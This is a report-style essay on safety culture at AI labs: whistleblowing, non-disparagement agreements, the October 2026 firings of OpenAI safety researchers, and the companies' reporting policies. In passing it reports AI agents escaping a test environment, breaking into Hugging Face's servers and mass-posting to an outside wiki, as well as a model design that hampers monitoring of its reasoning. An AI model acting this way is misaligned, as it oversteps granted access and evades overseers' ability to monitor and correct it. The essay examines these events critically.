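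OpenAI formed Joshua Achiam's Mission Alignment team in 2024 and closed it in February 2026, describing the closure as a routine reorganization. Achiam became chief futurist, then left in July. AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) reported that the company had not said whether anyone would replace him.

OpenAI's 2026 changes also affected Preparedness, which assesses whether models could cause severe harm. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Mia Glaese took charge across research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told WIRED that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

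Chen's reason deserves to be taken seriously, because a separate safety team may see a model only a few weeks before launch, when changing it is expensive. A safety researcher who works with the developers can object before the design is settled, but she may report to someone who oversees both her safety work and the model's completion. After the *Columbia* accident, investigators wanted NASA to separate those two jobs.

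Closing a team also does not necessarily end its work. To judge whether a merger helped, one would need to know how many people still do the work, how much computing power they have, and whether they have changed any launches since. OpenAI has not published enough to answer this. Its employees have to guess what the closures mean, and someone who has watched three teams disappear may conclude that safety work is bad for their career, whatever the reason for each closure.

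### What 1,324 employees signed

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement says that AI could help create a much better future, though this is not guaranteed. It says that AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society may need "the option to buy time," but every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask any company to slow down now.

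A copy of the list saved that day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories. By August 2 there were 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Coxon, Hubinger and Robinson signed, and so did many of their bosses, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

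So signing did not require defying management, at least at those two companies. The signatures show that many employees share a worry, but they are a poor test of whether those employees would contradict their bosses. Some signers' comments are a better sign of independence, because they criticize the signer's own company or industry. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his company was contributing to race dynamics that make a catastrophe more likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but said he had seen how it "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety."

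Although a chief executive signed, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, or nearly a quarter, were anonymous. They may have feared their managers, or perhaps strangers online, future employers or investors.

Some supporters thought the statement would work by showing people that they were not alone. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued that people at every lab, in China and the US, can coordinate once they see that the others also want to slow down. The silent employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed had no list of names to show them who agreed with them.

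The statement's wording was mild because it had to suit everyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, complained that it was "softpedaling". He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapsing would not open a joint statement by praising its potential to improve commutes. Mowshowitz answered in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that milder language had won more signatures and more important ones. The statement never mentions extinction, though Hubinger, who signed it, thinks there is more than a 10% chance of it. People can evidently weaken a warning to the public, as well as one to their superiors, even when they want it to succeed.

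### Doubt that leaves decisions alone

All this fits poorly with Alvesson and Spicer's theory of functional stupidity. Lab employees, including senior managers, publicly question the goal of their whole industry and give detailed reasons for continuing. If the theory predicts that staff will be confident and that doubters will seem odd, it is wrong about Anthropic and at least partly wrong about OpenAI.

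A revised version of the theory might hold, in which labs allow any amount of doubt about AI as long as it ends in the conclusion that the lab has to continue, a conclusion the race argument provides in advance. People can then be honest about the danger, feel better for having said so, and return to the same schedule. A particular manager would have to act on doubts about next month's model, whereas doubts about the industry can be left to governments.

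Some events fit this reading. On August 28, nine days before Pachocki's warning appeared, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, Nolan reported. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores has also pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company that feels trapped in a race should usually welcome rules that also bind its rivals, although OpenAI may have had other objections to these proposals.

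But the same behavior could come from people who have thought carefully and sincerely believe that taking part is best. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma who wants everyone to slow down should keep going while asking for an agreement that others can't break, which is roughly what the signatories did. Pachocki favored voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules. *The Next Web* treats Coxon and Hubinger as having accepted the same facts and reached different decisions. Neither seems to have decided without thinking it through.

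Labs have also sometimes changed their decisions. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, both it and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated such incidents. In September, after Coxon's resignation set off a wider debate, Amodei published a plan for more cautious development, as Dmytro Syzov's report on Robinson's resignation (2026) mentions. These changes followed a serious incident or a public outcry, so they do not show that an employee's quiet objection would have been enough.

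The two readings lead to different predictions about what happens when competitive pressure eases. If staff sincerely want to slow down together, we would expect them to push for it whenever it becomes possible, even without the federal government. They got an opening in September 2026, when the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called on the labs to set up a mutual pacing framework themselves, immediately, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, had already said when he signed *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

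*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter competing labs from cooperating on safety, even when the public would benefit. But antitrust law does not stop a company from saying which test results would make it delay its own model. The race argument has closed off questioning if no result would ever be enough to justify a delay, but not if staff who accept the argument can name such results in advance and their lab then acts on them.

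### The people nobody hears from

Public statements cannot settle which reading is right, because the people who make them are not representative of lab employees. Those who resign publicly are likely to be unusually worried, confident or able to afford quitting. Employees who speak up and stay tend to be senior, like Hubinger and Marks. People who raised a concern internally and got it fixed have no reason to write an essay about it, so their cases are probably missing.

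Even the signatories are a small minority of employees. Andrew Trask divided the number of signatories at each company as of July 28 by the number of employees it had on LinkedIn, and got roughly 10% for Anthropic, 3% for OpenAI and 2% for Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the statement, been afraid to sign, thought it too weak, or never read it.

Selection also affects what employees hear from one another. Suppose half the staff of a lab accept the race argument and half reject it. Each year 5% of the first group and 30% of the second leave, and nobody joins or changes their mind. After three years, 71% of those who remain accept the argument. A new employee might conclude that most people who think hard about the question end up agreeing, when the share rose only because those who disagreed left at a higher rate. Some of them may have gone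 to another lab, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic and as Coxon did before he gave up on both labs.

We would learn more from a confidential survey of randomly chosen employees than from another resignation. Researchers could ask them what evidence would convince them that their lab should delay its next model, whether they have seen any, and whom they told. If most can describe such evidence and say that someone examined it properly, that would support the view that the labs' openness about danger is sincere. If they talk easily about human extinction but hesitate to discuss the next launch, their openness about the larger danger is hiding a reluctance to question their own lab's decisions.

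## Confidentiality agreements, equity and dismissals at AI labs

An employee who knows which test result should delay her lab's next model may still have a lot to lose by saying so. When she joined, she probably signed a confidentiality agreement, which forbids her to share the company's private information. When she leaves, the company may ask her to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism even if it is true and reveals no secrets. The company can also fire her, and much of her pay may be equity, a stake in the company that becomes hers in stages, or "vests", over several years.

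Each of these gives employees more to lose by speaking up. In the earlier example, Lena risked goodwill worth 10 points to her for a fix worth 100, so she needed a better than one-in-ten chance of getting the fix. If she also expects to lose equity worth 60 points, she needs a better than seven-in-ten chance, which few warnings from a junior tester have.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it. Those who refused, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so when a former employee said nothing about OpenAI, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were content or bound by a contract.

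Companies often offer departing employees extra money in return for silence. Someone who turns down such an offer is no worse off, but OpenAI threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so former employees also depended on the company to let them sell.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, although he expected to lose his vested equity as a result. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article by campaigners for stronger legal protection, puts that equity at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

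Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause allowing it to do so should not have been in its documents. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promises not to criticize it, except where the company had made the same promise to them, and said it was removing non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers.

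A threat can work without anyone carrying it out. If a former employee has $2 million in equity and thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will cancel it if she criticizes the company, she faces an expected loss of $100,000 for speaking. If everyone had signed and kept quiet, OpenAI would have had no reason to take back any equity, so we can infer little about how many people the clause silenced from the fact that it never did.

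Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, though less widely. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained them, said it was removing them from its standard agreements, and promised not to enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns. Less is publicly known about the agreements at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The promises by OpenAI and Anthropic are more than two years old, and outsiders generally learn what a lab's contracts contain only when an employee shows them one. Confidentiality agreements remain normal across the industry.

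### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that their companies' broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (quoted in Sayidali and colleagues). Ordinary whistleblower laws offered them little protection because those laws cover people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

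They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- It will create an anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
- It will support open criticism, and let current and former employees discuss the risks of its technology publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
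- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the most demanding for a company, because it protects people who reveal secrets. The signatories limited it by agreeing that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that anyone with access to an adequate anonymous process should try that first. But somebody has to decide whether a process has failed. If managers carefully examine an employee's concern and reject it, she may feel that the process failed even though they think it worked.

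### The case for confidentiality

A leak about a danger, like a published paper, can help criminals or competitors, and details of a lab's computer systems could help spies steal a model. Labs have some reason to worry about security. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions the recent arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

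Having many witnesses makes both a warning and a harmful leak more likely. Suppose 100 employees know a dangerous detail, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that the public should have it. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), even though nearly all of them could have good judgment.

Confidentiality can help people speak up inside a company. Engineers who expect to see their memos in a newspaper may stop writing down their doubts. A lab may also give outside evaluators less access if it can't trust them, or its own staff, to keep secrets. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, said he knew of no law that protects employees who disclose information to private safety groups, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes him as adding that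 a legal dismissal could still be wrong.

These are good reasons to protect particular secrets, but they do not justify a non-disparagement agreement, which also covers opinions that would not help anyone build a weapon. Warnings that depend on secret evidence are harder to handle. An employee can say that her lab rushed its tests without revealing much, but the lab can deny it, and the documents that would prove it may describe the model's weaknesses. Showing them to a regulator, or to an evaluator who has promised secrecy, would be less risky than publishing them, but she would need to know beforehand that she was allowed to do so.

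### Dismissals in 2024 and January 2026

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had also spent time on safety. The Information reported that the company accused both men of leaking, but that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal.

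Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had also sent the board a memo about poor security, and that OpenAI had given the memo as a reason for firing him. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. Office politics may also have mattered, because he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. These explanations could all be partly true, since managers who resented the memo might have looked harder for a leak and found a real one.

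OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues write that the firing came within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The product was AI-generated erotica in ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said that she had sexually discriminated against a male coworker and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

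The timing is weak evidence, though it looks suspicious. Objecting to launches is part of a safety executive's job, so almost any dismissal would have come soon after an objection. The dispute is about what happened between two coworkers, and a company has good reason to keep that private whether or not the accusation is true.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni all worked on safety at OpenAI. In July, the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped. The agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the escape. OpenAI also brought in the nonprofit evaluator METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, which had six days to examine the company's records. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published its report in late August.

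On September 1, a news article described the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model. The design reportedly made it harder to follow the model's reasoning, which safety researchers read to check what a model is doing. OpenAI suspected a leak. Free Press Journal, summarizing a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, says that OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on the messaging app Signal. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), the company found that the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

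*The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on October 1. Each researcher says OpenAI gave a different reason for the firing. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email.

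On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny that they were the source of the article about Astra and say the article damaged their effort to get AI companies to agree to limit models that people cannot monitor. They write that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. They also write that Wang had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove her access once she no longer needed it. The department failed to do so, and when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

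The researchers asked OpenAI to make sure people can still monitor its most advanced models, tell employees clearly how they may work with outside groups, and keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees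 question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says that its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues say that the company was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was going on. Both could be right if they mean different policies. For example, OpenAI could have had a clear ban on sharing model designs but no settled rules for talking to METR. OpenAI has not said publicly which policies it means. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, but that description could cover many things.

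Critics found the timing of the firings absurd because on September 12, less than three weeks before the news broke, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. This fairly describes how the firings looked, but a company can open its files to auditors without letting every employee decide what to send them. Because Redwood had a part in the investigation, a message to Greenblatt might have been legitimate or forbidden depending on when it was sent and what it was about.

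On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offense. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of November 13.

The lawmakers also repeated a report in *The New York Times* that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. By this account, Constantin writes, the executives answered that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If so, the executives heard the warning but gave priority to the schedule.

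### Telling retaliation from discipline

Retaliation means treating someone badly *because* they raised a concern. Outsiders can see that a person objected and later lost her job, but not whether she lost it because she objected.

Suppose a lab fires 5% of its staff each year for reasons unrelated to safety, and 40 employees raise serious concerns. About two of the 40 will lose their jobs that year even if nobody retaliates. If managers force out two more as punishment, outsiders will see about four dismissals and be unable to tell which were unfair. Four dismissals would also be weak evidence of retaliation, because there is about a 14% chance that at least four of the 40 would be fired without it.

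A higher rate of dismissals among safety staff would be weak evidence of retaliation. Those who work with outside evaluators handle more sensitive material and have more chances to break a rule in conversation, so even a fair company might fire more of them.

A dismissal can also involve both a real violation and retaliation. If half the researchers at a lab break a rule against discussing their work on Signal, and the lab searches only its critics' phones, it will catch only critics. They will have broken the rule, but the lab would not have caught them if they had not criticized it.

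OpenAI has given few details about the dismissals, which is only weak evidence about whether they were justified. A company that fired people on a pretext would want to hide the evidence, but a company with a good case might also stay quiet to protect its secrets, avoid a lawsuit or spare its former employees embarrassment. The three employees' accounts are detailed and sound sincere, but people who lose their jobs seldom think they deserved it, and the three may not know everything the investigators found.

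### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

Colleagues usually can't tell why someone was fired either, but they still have to decide how to behave. Suppose an OpenAI researcher wants to ask someone at METR about a strange test result. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the company fired her three colleagues for ordinary safety work. She puts her own chance of being fired over the conversation at 10% if it did, and at zero if it didn't. Her overall risk is 3%, which is a lot for one question. She may decide not to ask, even though she thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth.

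Uncertainty about the rules makes this worse. Korbak and colleagues write that if last month's normal conduct is now a firing offense, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is". People who don't know exactly what the company forbids are safest avoiding anything that might be forbidden, including conversations the company would have welcomed. The research leader's assurance that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns would not help the researcher with a question for METR, because she still wouldn't know which details she could include.

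Employees often test a doubt on colleagues in private before they raise it officially. The phone searches could also make them less willing to do so if they think the security team might read the conversation.

It is unknown how far any of this has happened at OpenAI. The claim that its employees are now afraid comes mainly from the three people it fired, who no longer work there and have a stake in the matter. The claim is plausible, since fear spreads easily through second-hand stories, but some employees may have been reassured that the company acts against leaks. A clear explanation would frighten fewer people than a vague one. If OpenAI had told its staff exactly which rule the three broke, leaving out any secrets, employees who had never done anything similar could have relaxed.

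### Evidence that would settle a disputed case

Neil Johnston's test for blame, which Reason recommended, is whether someone with the same training and experience would have done the same thing. A similar test for retaliation is whether OpenAI would also have fired an employee who did exactly what Korbak did but had never argued with the company about safety. If so, the dismissal was discipline, though perhaps harsh. If OpenAI would only have warned that employee, Korbak's dismissal was retaliation, even if Korbak broke a rule.

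To apply the test, an investigator would need to know how the rule was worded at the time, whether employees had seen it, and how the company treated others who broke it. She would also need to know who ordered the inquiry and whether it covered everyone who knew about Astra's design or only people with a reputation for dissent. Some of the most useful records in the three researchers' case would be routine ones.

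| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | His messages to METR, and the rules for the investigation on the day he sent them |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | The documents he shared, and what his managers wrote back |
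| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She opened one by accident and reported it | Email logs, and her requests to the IT department |

Some of the evidence may be gone, because disappearing messages can destroy proof that a conversation was innocent as well as hide a leak. Greenblatt's memory of the chats would be a poor substitute. In the January 2026 case, the important evidence would be the date of the coworker's complaint, any witness statements, and records of how OpenAI had handled similar complaints about people who had not opposed a launch.

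OpenAI and the researchers could agree on an outside investigator, share the records in confidence, and have only the investigator's conclusions published, so that no secrets become public. Wang's case might be the easiest to settle, since the logs could show how many sensitive emails she opened and when. Opening several over a period of weeks would be a good reason to fire her, but it would be a poor one if she opened a single email, reported it within minutes and had already asked IT to remove her access.

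## Internal channels for raising and escalating concerns

An escalation channel is a defined route for taking a concern past the people who would normally handle it. It can help while the decision in question is still open, whereas an investigator can settle a disputed dismissal only after the employee has lost her job. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all say they have such channels, but they promise different things, and an employee may not discover the gaps until she needs to use one.

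### The parts of a working channel

Lena, the tester in the earlier example, would need a channel with eight parts.

| Part | What Lena gets from it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Somewhere to take her concern besides her manager | Her manager can end the matter by ignoring it |
| Anonymity with two-way contact | She can answer questions without giving her name | She has to expose herself or send a note that nobody can follow up |
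| Impartial receiver | Someone with no stake in the launch reads her report | The reader may put the launch or the company's legal position first |
| Deadlines | She knows when to expect an answer | Her report can wait in a queue until after the launch |
| Investigation | A qualified person examines the records | The company takes her manager's word for what they contain |
| Feedback | She learns what the company decided and why | She assumes that nobody acted, and keeps quiet next time |
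| Appeal | Somebody else can correct a wrong answer | One reviewer's mistake is final |
| Route around executives | She can take a complaint about a vice president to the board | The vice president may control the inquiry |

Anonymity changes Lena's calculation about whether to speak up. When she expected to lose 10 points of goodwill, she needed a better than 10% chance of a fix. If reporting anonymously cut that loss to 3 points, any chance above 3% would be enough. But anonymity can also lower the chance of a fix, because investigators who can't ask her which three of her 200 tasks she means may drop the matter.

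Evidence from other industries gives some support for anonymous reporting. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Its findings suggest that government whistleblower programs work better when they let people report anonymously, protect them, and pay them. Because all 30 people came forward, the cases can't show how many others stayed silent for lack of an anonymous route.

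Anonymity offers less protection in a small team. If only Lena and two colleagues have read the records, her manager has at least a one-in-three chance of guessing who wrote the report. Software can't fix this, but an investigator can make guessing harder by asking for the records of the whole test program instead of just those three tasks.

A deadline for answering concerns helps only if it falls before the decision in question. Lena has a week until the launch, so a company that promises to answer every report within 30 days could keep its promise and still reply 23 days after the launch.

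An investigation also has to be fair to the people accused. Korbak and colleagues write that one allegation that circulated after their dismissal concerned a memo to the board. They say the company never raised the allegation with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

### One concern under OpenAI's policy

OpenAI issued the current version of its Raising Concerns Policy on January 12, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns, and treats the two very differently.

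Suppose Lena worked at OpenAI and found that a manager had deliberately skipped a safety test that company policy required. She could report this misconduct to her own manager, Compliance, HR, the legal department or the security team. She could also use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous spoken or written reports and lets the company reply without learning who she is.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a policy. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the person who made the report gets an update within 30 days of making it.

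For some kinds of misconduct, the company may contact the person again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has retaliated. The policy's examples are retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace, so Lena might not get this check for reporting a skipped test. The check would also come too early to catch a poor evaluation or a missed promotion six months later.

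Now suppose the team ran every required test and nobody broke a rule, but Lena thinks the results show the model is dangerous. This is an AI safety concern. OpenAI encourages her to raise it first in ordinary discussion, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context, but she can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

Compliance and people who know the subject then consider whether the right people have made, or are making, the decision "based on sufficient information." If so, they can leave the decision alone. Otherwise, they can take the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The policy sets no deadline for the review and does not delay a launch while it is under way.

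There are good reasons to treat the two kinds of report differently. An investigator can establish whether someone skipped a test, but whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgment that a compliance officer is seldom the best person to make. Asking who had what information could also catch serious failures. The official who ran the shuttle program never heard that Thiokol's engineers wanted to postpone the *Challenger* launch, so the launch decision would have failed OpenAI's test. Lena's case would fail it too, provided that Compliance looked at what the executive received, which was only the words "no blocking issues".

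The test gives much less protection when executives know everything and still make a bad decision. If, as reported, OpenAI executives heard that monitoring was inadequate but put the schedule first, the right people had the information, and compliance could close the concern without anyone asking whether they had chosen well.

An employee may also struggle to tell the categories apart. The policy lists noncompliance with OpenAI's safety framework as an AI safety concern, but intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Lena can tell that nobody ran a test, but not whether the manager skipped it on purpose. If Compliance assumes that he forgot, her report may lose both its deadlines and formal investigation.

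The policy is poorly suited to concerns about conduct that breaks no clear rule. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The company then promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behavior by its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Without such a framework, an employee who thought the public should know about the episode would have had trouble naming a rule the company had broken.

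The companies' survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment of AI labs by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, point to the same gap. When asked which concerns their policies explicitly cover, Anthropic and Meta selected misleading communications to outsiders about what their AI can do, but OpenAI did not.

OpenAI's policy lets people report to outside authorities, including regulators and Congress, without telling the company first. METR and Redwood Research are not such authorities, and the policy counts unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The policy therefore doesn't settle how much a researcher may tell an outside evaluator, which was at issue in at least two of the October dismissals.

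The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, criticized OpenAI's previous policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new one the most comprehensive from any frontier developer and finds that it wholly or partly meets eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The praise is somewhat more credible because Koch, one of AIWI's leaders, is a sharp critic of the company.

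AIWI still found no appeals process, no separate process for complaints about senior leaders, and little evidence that Compliance is independent of the legal department, HR and the executives. The policy also doesn't mention the monthly updates that a California law requires for some reports. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things in practice, but employees couldn't tell from reading the policy.

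### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic first published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has a broader policy for violations of law and company rules, but keeps it internal.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the December version of the policy, which let employees report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside provider. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, and reports about him went to Anthropic's president. The officer oversees the framework and understands it well, but he may also have approved the decision an employee is complaining about. Sending complaints about one executive to another is better than sending them to the executive concerned, but both may want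 the same launch to go ahead.

Anthropic has since revised the policy. It told the Future of Life Institute that the February 2026 update added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might breach the framework. Asking informally could suit Lena, who has three odd results and isn't sure they break a rule. The institute examined a version dated March 24 and gave it 0 out of 10 for each of four features: a deadline for acknowledging reports, a deadline for feedback, an appeal, and a separate channel for reports about senior executives.

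AIWI also credits Anthropic as the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its channel. If Anthropic regularly published how many people use the channel and what happens to their reports, outsiders could judge whether it works.

Google DeepMind has not published a whistleblowing policy. Google's code of conduct lists places to report concerns and forbids retaliation. In its 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute, Google described deadlines of seven days for acknowledging a report, 30 days for an update and 90 days for an outcome. It said that people could go to regulators if it missed a deadline. As described, this is better than OpenAI's policy, but outsiders can't verify Google's description.

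Meta summarizes its whistleblower policy in its code of conduct but doesn't publish the policy itself. By July 2026 it was developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework, with an option to report anonymously. All reports would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so an employee with a concern about either of them would need another route.

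xAI has published no policy either, and the most recent details come from its answers in 2025. It accepted anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the sender's identity, and it set no deadlines. Of the kinds of concern on the institute's list, its policy explicitly covered only violations of law. A model that hides what it does may break no law, so Lena would have had little to rely on there.

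### What the Future of Life Institute's scores measure

The Future of Life Institute scored the companies' policies out of 10 in November 2025 and again in July 2026. Each score combines 29 items drawn largely from international standards for whistleblowing. The table shows the overall scores and the scores for three of the five categories that make them up.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
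|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, November 2025 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Overall, July 2026 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Channels and access, 2025 to 2026 | 7 to 6 | 8 to 8 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 7 | 3 to 3 |
| Investigation, 2025 to 2026 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 0 |
| Quality control, 2025 to 2026 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 0 |

In both rounds, the companies did much better at offering places to report than at explaining what happens next. They showed almost no quality control, which includes tracking outcomes, keeping proper records, training staff and hiring an outside auditor. Promising an answer by a certain date and then publishing how often the company met that deadline takes more work than setting up a hotline, and it can be embarrassing.

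Some of the improvement since November is real. OpenAI's investigation score rose from 2 to 6, mainly because the January policy introduced deadlines, which earned full marks from the institute. But those deadlines apply only to misconduct, and OpenAI still promises none for the AI safety concerns that matter most here.

Other score changes reflect the grading more than the companies' policies. Google told the institute in 2026 that its policy had not changed since the previous year, yet its score rose by 0.7, more than OpenAI's did after OpenAI rewrote its policy. Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the institute's survey, which it had not done in 2025. The increase may reflect more disclosure to the institute rather than more protection for employees.

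The order of the top three companies means very little, because at least one mark looks wrong. In July the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous reporting with two-way contact, although OpenAI promised this in its January policy. Changing this item to 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google's. The institute also gave OpenAI 10 for having a separate route for complaints about executives, but AIWI found no separate process.

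The scores also depend on what companies disclose, since the institute gives no points for missing information. xAI could treat its staff better than its score of 1.0 suggests, and Google could treat its staff worse than its 5.6 suggests. AIWI's *AI Companies* mentions a comparison of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that ranked Google in the bottom three. The institute, relying partly on Google's own answers, ranked it first in November 2025.

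Even a perfect written policy wouldn't show how a company behaves. OpenAI published its improved policy the same month it dismissed an executive who had opposed a product launch. The reason for the dismissal is disputed, but the policy's score would be the same whichever side is right. The institute itself warns that Meta has reasonable scores even though it is enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaches it.

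### Whether staff know and trust the channels

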